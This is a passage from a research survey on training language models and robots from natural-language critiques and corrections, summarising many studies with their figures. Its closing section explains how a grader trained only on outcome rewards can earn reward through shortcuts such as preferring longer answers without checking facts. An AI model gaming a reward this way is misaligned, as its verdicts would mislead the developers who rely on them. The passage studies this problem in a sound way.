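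Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback on each attempt helps to distinguish between any two hypotheses that disagree about its reward. A critique that discusses only the layout of a proof doesn't meet this condition. The guarantees for their learning algorithm also require that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the true hypothesis is among those it considers, and that the feedback is unbiased. Unbiased feedback can contain errors, but the true hypothesis must fit it, on average, at least as well as any alternative. A critic that regularly objected to correct vote counts would be biased, and more of its feedback would not help.

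The theory shows how much information a critique can hold, but not how much a policy absorbs when its parameters change. The learner in the proofs selects hypotheses explicitly and does not train a network. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which a language model proposes hypotheses and chooses moves in Battleship and Minesweeper. It beat ordinary prompting, but the model's parameters stayed the same. The example also exaggerates the advantage of critiques over rewards, because a language model rarely has to guess blindly among all possible steps.

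### Whether these methods still need a trustworthy score

Critics of this approach object that a critique only proposes a change, and there must still be a way to check that the change is an improvement. If that check is a reliable score, the critique has not replaced the score.

| Method | Where a score or check enters |
|---|---|
| Imitation of revisions | A model judges which revision to use |
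| Critique-GRPO | Correctness decides which revisions take priority and what reward they earn |
| GOLF | Only revisions with full reward join the group |
| Self-distillation (Song and colleagues) | The reward sets the size and direction of each update |
| SDPO | The loss has no reward, but passing attempts serve as feedback |
| Feedback modeling | The critique loss has no reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning runs alongside it |

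The objection is weakest against imitation of revisions. The model that selected the revisions was only slightly better than chance, but the revisions were still useful because a person had written each critique. The objection applies fully to Critique-GRPO, GOLF and Song and colleagues' self-distillation, which all reward the revision. Critique-GRPO can take this reward from the verdict at the end of a model's critique, but then one mistaken critique can both lead the revision astray and give it the wrong reward. GOLF has a similar weakness on chat tasks, where the same model writes the critiques and also sets the rewards, by comparing each output with a reference answer from GPT-4o.

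Much of SDPO's success comes from attempts that passed the tests, so it is less of an exception than it looks. If any attempt in the group passes, SDPO shows it to the teacher as a correct solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with passing solutions alone and 48.3% with both. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by sending correct attempts to GRPO and failed ones to SDPO, so a correctness check determines how the policy learns from each attempt.

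Better evidence for training on text without a score comes from problems that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train on one such problem at a time, with feedback on failed attempts before any had passed. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find a solution. Training on the text guided the search, though a test still had to confirm the solution.

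Supporters can accept the objection and still defend critiques, because the critique leads the policy to answers it would not otherwise have reached and the score filters out bad ones. If a critique misstated the council's vote count, the revision would contain the wrong count, but a reliable score would filter it out. SDPO and feedback modeling lack this safeguard, since neither the token-level comparison nor the prediction loss depends on whether the critique is true. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

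## Robots that infer what people want from their remarks

Tests and answer keys can rarely score a household robot's behaviour, because no program can check whether the robot carried a cup across the room the way its owner likes. Robotics researchers therefore infer the reward from people's remarks. The robot treats each remark, a short critique of what it just did, as evidence of what the person values, then looks for behaviour that earns the inferred reward.

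Researchers usually model the reward for a path, meaning the robot's whole movement from start to finish, as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The features are properties of the path that the robot can measure, such as speed or distance from a person. A positive weight means the person wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means they want less. The robot doesn't know the weights.

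### What a comparison and a remark reveal

Suppose a robot carries a cup past a vase, and its owner's reward depends on distance from the vase and speed, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Path A has distance 2 and speed 6. Path B has distance 6 and speed 4. If the owner prefers B, then

6 w_distance + 4 w_speed > 2 w_distance + 6 w_speed

which simplifies to 2 w_distance > w_speed. An owner who worries about the vase fits this result. So does one who doesn't care about the vase and dislikes fast robots.

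Now suppose the owner sees only path A and says "stay further from the vase". The remark shows that w_distance is positive. The owner could also have said "closer to the vase", "faster" or "slower", and presumably asked for the most valuable change. If one point on either scale is a comparable change, then w_distance must be larger than the absolute value of w_speed. If every direction of the two weights is equally likely beforehand, the comparison rules out half of the possibilities (one bit of information) and the remark rules out three quarters (two bits).

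The remark doesn't show how the owner would trade distance against speed. An owner with a weight of 1 on distance and 0.9 on speed would say the same thing as one with weights of 1 and 0. A comparison could distinguish them. For example, only the first owner would switch to a path that is one point closer to the vase and two points faster.

### Praise, instructions and descriptions

People don't always name a feature in their remarks. To study what they say, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, recruited 104 pairs of people for an online game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent messages after each of ten levels. The messages took three forms, which concerned different features.

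| Form | Example | Features concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Those of the objects just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | Those of the objects in that corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Those named |

Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of levels, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved.

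Sumers and colleagues turned each message into a data point for a regression. They scored its tone with a standard program and modeled the score as the average weight of the features concerned, plus noise. Each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. A message that blue squares are valuable, with a tone of +13, moves the weight for blue squares to 12.7. Praise is less precise. If the learner has collected one blue square and one yellow circle, praise with a tone of +17 moves both weights to 16.3, even if the circle was worth negative points.

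The experiment compared three artificial learners. The literal learner used only these rules. The pragmatic learner also treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as a recommendation, and after each message it lowered the weights of the features the teacher had left out. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights from the message and the objects collected.

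Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. The literal learner averaged 34.7% of the best possible score over the ten levels, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores, had averaged 44.3%. The pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptive messages. In a separate test with only those messages, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6%.

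Teachers' omissions were therefore informative, at least in this game. Learners could reach only one corner per level, so they lost little by ignoring an object that nobody had mentioned. The game also had only a few colours and shapes, which keyword rules could recognise.

### Comparative language feedback

A robot arm in a kitchen needs a more flexible link between words and movement. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) use data to learn that link for remarks that ask for a change, such as "move farther from the stove".

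Their training data consist of pairs of paths, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. The phrases don't express preferences. "Move faster" fits any pair in which the second path is faster, whether or not anyone wants speed. One network converts each path into a vector φ, and a language model, T5, converts the phrase into a vector ψ. For a change from path A to path B, the loss is

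loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

The loss is small when the step from path A to path B points in the same direction as the phrase. Paths and phrases therefore share a space, where adding a phrase to a path gives the position of a changed path. In tests on new paths and phrases for two simulated robot arms, the phrase pointed in the right direction 84.9% of the time for one arm and 82.9% for the other.

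To learn a person's reward, the robot shows one path and receives one remark. The position φ + ψ represents an imaginary path that follows the remark, and Yang and colleagues draw two conclusions about it. The person should prefer it to the original path, and should also prefer it to the paths that other remarks, ψ′, would have produced. Both conclusions enter the reward model r through the Bradley-Terry formula:

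loss = −log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)) − average of log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

The average covers a sample of phrases the person could have used. In the vase example, the robot learns from the first term that w_distance is positive, and from the second that distance matters more than speed. In simulation, the two terms together worked better than either alone, and the robot needed fewer answers to learn than it did with comparisons.

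If r were a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, φ would cancel out of both terms, and the remark would have the same effect whether the robot had brushed the vase or passed two metres away. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, so the remark's effect can depend on the original path.

The robot can also use the shared space to improve a path without learning a reward. It searches a fixed set of paths for the one whose difference from the current path best matches the remark, shows it, and asks for another remark. In simulation, paths improved over 15 rounds but fell short of the best available. The robot ignores earlier remarks in each round, so if a person asks it to avoid the pan and then to move faster, it can return to its original path.

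Ten people tested both uses on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. In the path-improvement study, some participants were satisfied quickly and others needed many rounds, perhaps because none of the 32 available paths was what they wanted. In the reward-learning study, each person gave 20 remarks and, separately, 20 comparisons, and rated the robot's best path after every five.

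Participants' survey ratings averaged 23.9% higher for the language method than for comparisons. Each answer also took 11.3% less time, including typing, because participants watched one path instead of two. Ratings of the robot's chosen paths were significantly higher over the whole session, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. More participants found remarks time-efficient (nine, versus one for comparisons), but more found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for remarks).

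These results favour remarks, but the sample is small and participants knew which method they were rating. The time per answer also leaves out the preparation that the language method needed. Before the study, the researchers had collected 321 paths in the same kitchen and matched them with 496 phrases. The robot can't reliably interpret remarks about objects missing from that data.

### Choosing which path to show

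The robot in that study showed paths at random. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method to choose the path expected to yield the most information:

information gain = uncertainty about the remark − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The first quantity is high when the robot can't predict what the person will say. The second is high when someone with known preferences might still say several things, for instance because the path has two equally serious faults. A good path is therefore one where the person can easily choose what to say but the robot can't easily predict it.

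Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to care only about the vase or only about speed. Taking a slow path close to the vase would help it learn which, because an owner who cares about the vase would say "further from the vase" and one who cares about speed would say "faster". A slow path far from the vase is less useful, since an owner who cares only about the vase would have no obvious remark to make.

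In simulation, choosing paths this way led to faster learning than showing random ones. In a new study with ten people, it raised subjective scores by 8.31% on average. The simulated comparison method still received random pairs, although earlier researchers had developed ways to choose informative ones, so the experiments don't show how remarks on well-chosen paths perform against well-chosen comparisons. Hirota and colleagues also acknowledge that the original reward-learning study may have been biased, because all its participants had just practised giving remarks in the path-improvement study.

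### When the robot has the wrong features

No set of weights can make a robot avoid a laptop if its features don't include distance from the laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses remarks to correct the list of features. Suppose a robot carrying coffee keeps away from a wooden bowl, and its owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then makes up to three edits, in this order:

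1. **Add:** if no existing feature covers the remark, it writes code for a new one, here distance from the laptop.
2. **Generalise:** it infers the purpose behind the remark and widens the feature to match, here to all electronic devices.
3. **Mask:** it removes features that no longer seem relevant, here distance from the bowl.

FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations, which are examples of the path the person wants, rather than from the remark. The paper's reason for this division is that one demonstration fits many possible lists of features, while a remark can name the right feature directly.

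The first tests used a small grid on which a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous ground. Each scenario began with a faulty list of features that needed specific edits. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
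| Starts with a long list and only masks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the list with a single prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The next test gave a simulated Franka arm sequences of five remarks, with the objects on the table changing between remarks. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two remarks and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. These scenarios were designed to require all three edits at some point, so they favour FLEX and don't show how often each fault occurs in an ordinary home.

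Twelve people then wrote their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly above the method that only adds features on task performance, understanding of intent and avoidance of unintended effects. Its advantage over the method that only masks features was significant only for understanding of intent. Participants watched the arm in simulation because some competing methods made it move erratically. A later test combined their written corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm. FLEX learned the right reward from these, but nobody has yet used FLEX to correct a physical robot while the robot was working.

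### Comparisons made by vision-language models

A comparison's low information content matters less when no person has to make it. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can compare a robot's results thousands of times. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, use such a model to train a robot from a one-sentence description of the goal:

1. The policy practises in simulation and stores images of the results.
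2. The vision-language model receives two of these images, describes how well each meets the goal, and then names the better one or reports no clear difference.
3. The preference labels train a reward model for the policy, as in RLHF.

The written analysis is a critique, but the reward model receives only the label. Leaving the analysis out lowered performance on three of the four tasks tested.

Across seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope, RL-VLM-F beat every other automatic reward in the study. On six tasks, it did at least as well as training on labels derived from the task's true reward. One alternative used the same kind of model to score single images from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison of two failed attempts can still favor the one that made slightly more progress.

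The labels were less accurate when the two images showed similar progress. *RL-VLM-F* also judges single images, which can't show how fast the arm moved or what it passed on the way. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) later trained the policy directly on such preferences, much as DPO does for language models.

Failing to tell similar images apart is a serious problem in practice, since a gripper one millimetre out of place can miss its object. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two closely matched images showed more progress. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time on eight simulated kitchen tasks, where guessing would score 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 93.6% after training on the robot's own successes and failures.

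The training pairs require only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. In a successful attempt, a later image counts as better than an earlier one. When a success and a failure begin from the same position, each image from the success counts as better than the image from the failure at the same moment. Some of these labels must be close to arbitrary, because the two attempts can look identical until one goes wrong. Even so, leaving out the failures made the critic 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures.

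Sudhakar and colleagues use their critic, which outputs a choice and no text, while the robot is working. The policy proposes 100 possible next movements, and the system keeps five that differ widely. A video model predicts the result of each, the critic compares all ten pairs of results, and the robot makes the movement that wins the most comparisons.

| Real-robot task | Policy alone | With critic |
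|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Pick up a Lego block | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Put a Lego block in a bowl | 6 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Push a bowl onto a mat (overlap with target) | 0.140 | 0.321 |

The success rate on the first three tasks rose by 11 percentage points on average, although a gain of two successes in 50 could be chance. Over 18 simulated tasks, it rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. It improved on twelve tasks and fell on five, including four of the five that involved picking up an object and putting it elsewhere. The simulator supplied the predicted images in these tests, so errors by the video model can't explain the losses. On the real robot, predicting five results took about 25 seconds on eight data-centre GPUs, which is too slow for most household work.

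These systems judge progress towards a goal that someone has already stated. They can determine whether the cup is on the block, but they still need each owner to indicate how close to the vase the robot may go.

### Vague remarks and unmentioned features

People's remarks are often vague. For example, a driver who shouts "Stay away!" near a traffic cone and a puddle could mean either. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) resolves such remarks by combining them with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. The turn alone is ambiguous too, because steering away from the cone may take the car out of its lane and into the puddle.

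QuickLAP gives a language model the remark and a description of the correction. The model picks out the relevant features, suggests a change s to each weight, and states its confidence. If c is the change that the physical correction made to a feature, the update is

new weight = old weight + (v × c + s) / (p × v + 1)

Here v is the uncertainty of the suggestion, and p measures how strongly the robot holds on to the old weight. If p is 1 for a relevant feature, v might be 0.1 after a clear remark such as "Stay away from cones", and the update uses 91% of the suggestion and 9% of the physical change. After a vague remark such as "Stay away!", v might be 4, and the update uses 20% of the suggestion and 80% of the physical change. For an irrelevant feature, p might be 100, so after a vague remark the update uses only about 1% of the physical change.

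On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering alone, 0.30 when remarks only selected the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. A version that relied entirely on the language model's suggestions did about as well in simulation. But when 15 people used a real steering wheel and their own words, the full method had significantly lower error than that version. The physical correction therefore seems to matter more with real speakers.

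A remark about one feature may also imply something about others. The methods make different assumptions about what the person left out:

| Method | Treatment of unmentioned features |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner (Sumers and colleagues) | Lowers their weights |
| Comparative feedback (Yang and colleagues) | Assumes that changing them would help less |
| QuickLAP | Leaves their weights almost unchanged |
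| FLEX | Widens the named feature to similar objects and may delete others |

Suppose the owner says "stay further from the vase" and doesn't mention speed because the speed is already right. The pragmatic learner would wrongly infer that speed is undesirable, while QuickLAP would leave the weight on speed unchanged. But if the owner's real concern is fragile objects, QuickLAP could need another remark to cover the wine glasses, while FLEX might cover them without one. FLEX's guess relies on common sense, and its developers acknowledge that it works poorly for unusual personal preferences. If an owner wants to protect a borrowed laptop but doesn't mind splashes on an old phone, the robot would avoid both. None of these studies compares the assumptions on the same remarks.

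Remarks are also imprecise about amounts. Yang and colleagues train all phrase vectors to have about the same length, which leaves little room to distinguish "slightly further" from "much further". FLEX ignores the "even" in "even further" and relies on demonstrations. Language models may not be able to fill in the missing amounts alone. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), people's one-sentence corrections rescued some failed robot attempts and a model's corrections rescued none, apparently because people judged size and timing better. Comparisons are well suited to measuring trade-offs, and MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) updates its estimate of a person's preferences from both remarks and rankings of paths.

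## Robots that change their behaviour when corrected in words

The methods in the previous section treat "stay further from the vase" as evidence of what the robot's owner values. A robot can also treat the remark as a correction and move away from the vase immediately. The corrected movement can then become training data, so that the owner doesn't have to repeat the remark. This approach needs no model of the owner's preferences, but the robot must be able to turn the words into movement.

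### From overruling a robot to retraining it

People have long corrected robots by taking over the controls, which requires equipment and some skill. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the takeover with a sentence. Their system, OLAF, works after the event:

1. A policy trained on human demonstrations attempts a task. A user who sees it going wrong stops the robot and types a correction, such as "move to your left".
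2. GPT-4 reads the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects, and a list of simple movements. It picks the movement that best fits the correction.
3. OLAF adds this movement to the recorded actions from just before the stop.
4. The policy trains on the altered recordings together with the original demonstrations.

OLAF alters only a short stretch of the recording because people usually take one or two seconds to notice a mistake and react. It assumes that the robot was doing well before that stretch.

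On four simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 46% of the time on average after training on unaltered recordings and 64% after training on recordings that OLAF had altered. It reached 55% when GPT-4 chose the movements without seeing any correction, so about half of the gain didn't depend on the user's words. On a real arm, where people also took over physically, OLAF raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one pick-and-place task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another.

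*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot that acts on spoken corrections immediately. Its high-level policy issues a short command every four seconds, such as "pick up the bag", and its low-level policy turns the command into joint movements. A user can say "stop" and then give a correction, which temporarily replaces the high-level command. The system saves the correction with the camera images and later trains the high-level policy to issue similar commands itself, leaving the low-level policy unchanged.

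The table shows the gains in success rate over the original robot, in percentage points. Each range covers the successive stages of a task.

| Task | With live corrections | After retraining, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The retrained robot kept much of the benefit. The robot still often failed when a person gave live corrections, even though such a person is close to an ideal high-level policy. Shi and colleagues therefore concluded that further progress would have to come from the low-level policy.

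### Making corrections last

A correction is more valuable if it also helps in situations the person never saw. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system that stores corrections as written rules. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program that controls the robot through ready-made tools, including an object detector, a grasp generator and a motion planner. When the program fails, a person says what to change. The model rewrites the program and adds a general rule to a library, which it reads before later tasks. In one case, a person asked the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf. The model then wrote a rule that, when placing any object on a surface, the robot should move down until the arm meets a resistance of about 5 newtons, and only then open the gripper.

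The researchers tested ARCHITECT on a real Franka Panda arm, running each of eight tasks ten times. They compared it with Code as Policies, which writes a program once, and with π0 and π0.5, two *vision-language-action models*. These models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 18% |
| π0 | 28% |
| π0.5 | 36% |
| ARCHITECT, corrected by a vision-language model | 38% |
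| ARCHITECT, corrected by a person | 81% |

The comparison with the first three methods is uneven, because an expert had corrected ARCHITECT during up to five attempts at each task and nobody had corrected the others. π0.5 still did better than ARCHITECT on two of the simplest tasks. The last two rows are more informative because they differ only in who gave the corrections. People could see, for instance, that the gripper was releasing an object too high because the depth camera had misjudged the distance.

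Six other people then taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table. With the rules from that task and no further corrections, the robot placed a pasta box upright on a shelf for four of the six. Without the rules, it succeeded for none.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, store a correction as a formula that penalises certain movements. A person takes control when the robot is about to fail and describes the reason. A vision-language model then writes a cost of the form

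cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. If a mug has hit a coffee machine, the gate might open as the mug nears the machine's tray. The correction term would penalise getting too close to the machine, and the task term, weighted by λ, would penalise straying from the tray. The system checks that, in the recording, the gate times the correction term is higher just before the takeover than during it. If it isn't, the model revises the formula. When the gate opens in a later task and the penalty is high enough, the robot samples several movements from its unchanged policy, predicts their effects and carries out the movement with the lowest cost.

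A real arm running π0.5 completed 61.0% of the stages of three tasks after three to six corrections per task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The method's lead over the uncorrected policy was not statistically significant when objects had moved within a familiar scene. On a simulated coffee-mug task, eight corrections gave 84% success. A policy retrained to imitate the takeovers reached only 28%, although the paper gives conflicting counts of how many corrections that policy was trained on. The simulated robot had an unrealistic advantage because it used the simulator to predict the effects of its movements. The paper's abstract mentions transfer to related tasks, but the reported results cover only new object positions and new scenes.

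*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, instead of a person to correct a robot in a simulated kitchen. The model watches the robot and repeatedly picks the next unfinished step from a prepared list, such as turning on a particular burner. The robot's policy receives that step in place of the overall instruction. *CoachSI* keeps the successful runs, restores the overall instruction in their records and trains the policy on them. The policy thus learns to complete the task without a coach, much as a language model can learn to write a revision without seeing the critique behind it.

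The results below are for 18 multi-step tasks in kitchens that the policy had not trained in. All the training methods used the same amount of data.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach present | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| CoachSI, coach sees camera images | 56.8% |
| CoachSI, coach reads the simulator's data | 59.3% |

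The robot succeeded less often with the coach than without it, but the coached episodes produced useful training data. With the coach's help, the policy completed 28.7% of the episodes that it failed alone, which added about 15 percentage points to its overall success rate. It also failed many episodes that it had completed alone, which subtracted about 21 points. Training uses only the successful episodes, so it excludes these failures. The simulator can identify successes reliably, but in a real kitchen a person or another model would have to judge whether each run had succeeded.

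### What the controller can carry out

Tao and colleagues argue that their policies had the necessary skills and failed only at choosing the next step. The two policies they studied completed 79% and 86% of single-step tasks but often stalled during longer ones. Naming the correct step made a stalled policy 4.6 times as likely to complete it within the next 320 time steps. The completion rate rose from about 3% to 13%, so a stalled policy still usually did not complete the step in that time.

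Kwon and colleagues examined which failures a one-sentence correction can fix. They ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, and one annotator sorted the failed instructions by cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the instruction, for example "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picks the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
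| Reaches the right object but misjudges the movement | 23% | 22% |
| Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

The method can repair only misjudged movements. It cannot, for example, make the robot choose a different bowl. A person watches a video of the failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts the sentence into the direction, size and time window of a small push. The robot adds this push to the policy's own movements during that window and otherwise follows the policy.

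In simulation, the corrections turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of these attempts might have succeeded on a second try without a correction, but the researchers didn't test that. The results on a real xArm7 robot arm are more convincing. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it kept missing its grasps. One corrective sentence, reused for ten trials at a time, raised success from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30 with a new one. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, because the policy never got past the first step.

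A policy may also be able to make the right movement without having been trained on the words used to request it. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a small constant error to every movement of a simulated arm and had Claude Opus 5.5 describe how to compensate. Appending advice such as "push right, slightly" to the instruction lowered success from 42% to 16%. The policy moved the same way when the advice was reversed, so it was responding to the presence of the advice and not its content. After training to use such advice through a separate input, it succeeded 84% of the time.

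Developers can therefore widen the range of corrections that a controller can follow. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) does this by training the low-level policy on many styles of command, including small movements described without reference to any object. Developers can also learn which wordings work with an existing policy. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a model to reword instructions as the robot works and to predict when rewording would make things worse. In simulation, the robot succeeded 70.9% of the time when the model always reworded the instruction and 76.0% when it didn't reword in risky cases. Rewording can't supply a missing skill, such as pouring from a cup when the robot has learned only to pick things up and put them down.

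### Timing and context

A robot may fail to follow a correction that it could have followed a few seconds earlier, at the start of the task. In one of the *RoboThink* tests, the user changed the task after the robot had carried out three short batches of movements. The policy then completed the new task in 7% of episodes, because it had never trained on starting from the middle of a different task. Success rose to 91% when the robot first retraced its movements with the gripper open.

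A robot can't put spilled nuts back in a scoop by retracing its movements, so people correcting the trail-mix robot had to tell it to adjust its angle or move the bag before it poured. When a model gives the corrections, its response time adds to the delay. In *RoboThink*, each call to Claude Opus 5.5 took about eight seconds, and the robot stood still while it waited. OLAF avoids this delay by calling GPT-4 only after the attempt is over, so its corrections can help only with later attempts.

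Whether a correction is right also depends on the scene. "Move to the left" is good advice only while the target is on the left. OLAF trains the policy on the correction together with the camera images, so the policy can learn when to move left. OopsieRecover uses the gate for the same purpose. Kwon and colleagues' method does not adjust to the scene and repeats the same push at the same moment in every run. When they replayed one correction on all 50 runs of a microwave task, five of the nine failures became successes, but eight of the 41 successes became failures.

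### Comparison with revising text

A language model can nearly always attempt the revision a critic asks for. If a critic points out that Summary B of the council article has the wrong month, the model can replace "May" with "March" using the same ability it used to write the original sentence. The draft doesn't change while the critic is thinking, and the model can return to an earlier version at any time.

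In the Critique-GRPO experiments, most revisions were still wrong even with a step-by-step critique. A grader can still compare a failed revision with the original because it is a complete answer, but a failed robot correction may leave the task unfinished.

ARCHITECT falls between the two. Its language model can always rewrite the program, but the arm still has to carry it out, and most of the system's failures came from the grasping tool. The robot might drop the cup again even after a person correctly says "pick it up by the rim". When a correction fails to improve a robot's behaviour, the remark may have been wrong, come too late, or asked for something the controller couldn't do. A failed correction is therefore weaker evidence of a bad remark than a failed text revision is of a bad critique.

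## Whether a right verdict shows that the critique is sound

A grader's right verdict may be weak evidence that its critique is sound. Developers who train graders with an outcome reward alone assume it is strong evidence, because they expect a grader to need good reasoning to choose well.

### Guessing between two answers

Suppose a grader finds the deciding flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets all of the 60% right and half of the remaining 40%, so its accuracy is 80%. A quarter of its right verdicts are therefore lucky guesses.

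A grader of this kind guesses wrong as often as it guesses right, so if its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/a of its right verdicts. That share is 43% at an accuracy of 70% and 11% at 90%.

Guessing matters much less when there are many possible answers. If a model solves 60% of its math problems and guesses on the rest, and each problem has 1,000 equally plausible answers, fewer than one in a thousand of its right answers are guesses. For this reason, developers often remove multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. They can't rewrite a pairwise comparison this way, because it has only two possible answers.

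*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states formally that a grader's expected outcome reward is its probability of giving the right verdict, whatever its critiques are like.

Outcome rewards should favour finding the flaw over guessing, because a grader that finds the flaw receives a reward of 1 and one that guesses receives 0.5 on average. But they can also favour shortcuts over checking the facts. If the longer output is better in 75% of pairs, a grader that always chooses the longer one gets an average reward of 0.75. A grader that tries to check the facts but chooses correctly only 70% of the time gets 0.70.

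### How often right verdicts come with flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues, who built RM-NLHF, measured the problem in mathematics and in comparisons, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker. In mathematics, they checked models' solutions to MATH-500 problems against reference solutions and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare for every model tested. In comparisons, they checked graders' critiques against those that people had written about the same pairs.

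The human critiques came from HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group at Nvidia, describes how more than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of model outputs. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale and justified their choice in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words). Annotators of scientific questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use language models. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

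The first two columns below come from the RM-NLHF paper. The third can be calculated from them by assuming that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which was true of nearly all of them.

| Grader | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Accuracy when the critique was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 58% |
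| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 44% | 45% |

When their critiques were flawed, all three graders chose correctly about half the time, much as the guessing example predicts. But the figures can't show that they were guessing, because a shortcut that is unreliable on hard pairs would give similar results.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The grader rates both answers as factually correct and prefers the first because it is better organised. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The grader's verdict is right, but a policy trained with this grader would learn about organisation and nothing about accuracy.

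A wrong verdict is good evidence of a flawed critique, but a right verdict is much weaker evidence of a sound one. Checking whether the critique supports its own verdict doesn't help much, because a critique can argue coherently for the wrong answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, annotators read critiques by judges that had reached the wrong verdict. They could tell which verdict the judge had reached from 87% of these critiques, and only 2% pointed to the right one.

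### Rewarding overlap with human critiques

To train RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues turned the overlap with human critiques into a process reward. GPT-5 mini lists the key arguments in the human critique and in the grader's, and counts the ones that match. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same output. If the human critique reports a fatal error, that error is the only argument that counts on the human side. The overlap is then

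F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the grader's arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of human arguments that the grader made. The process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

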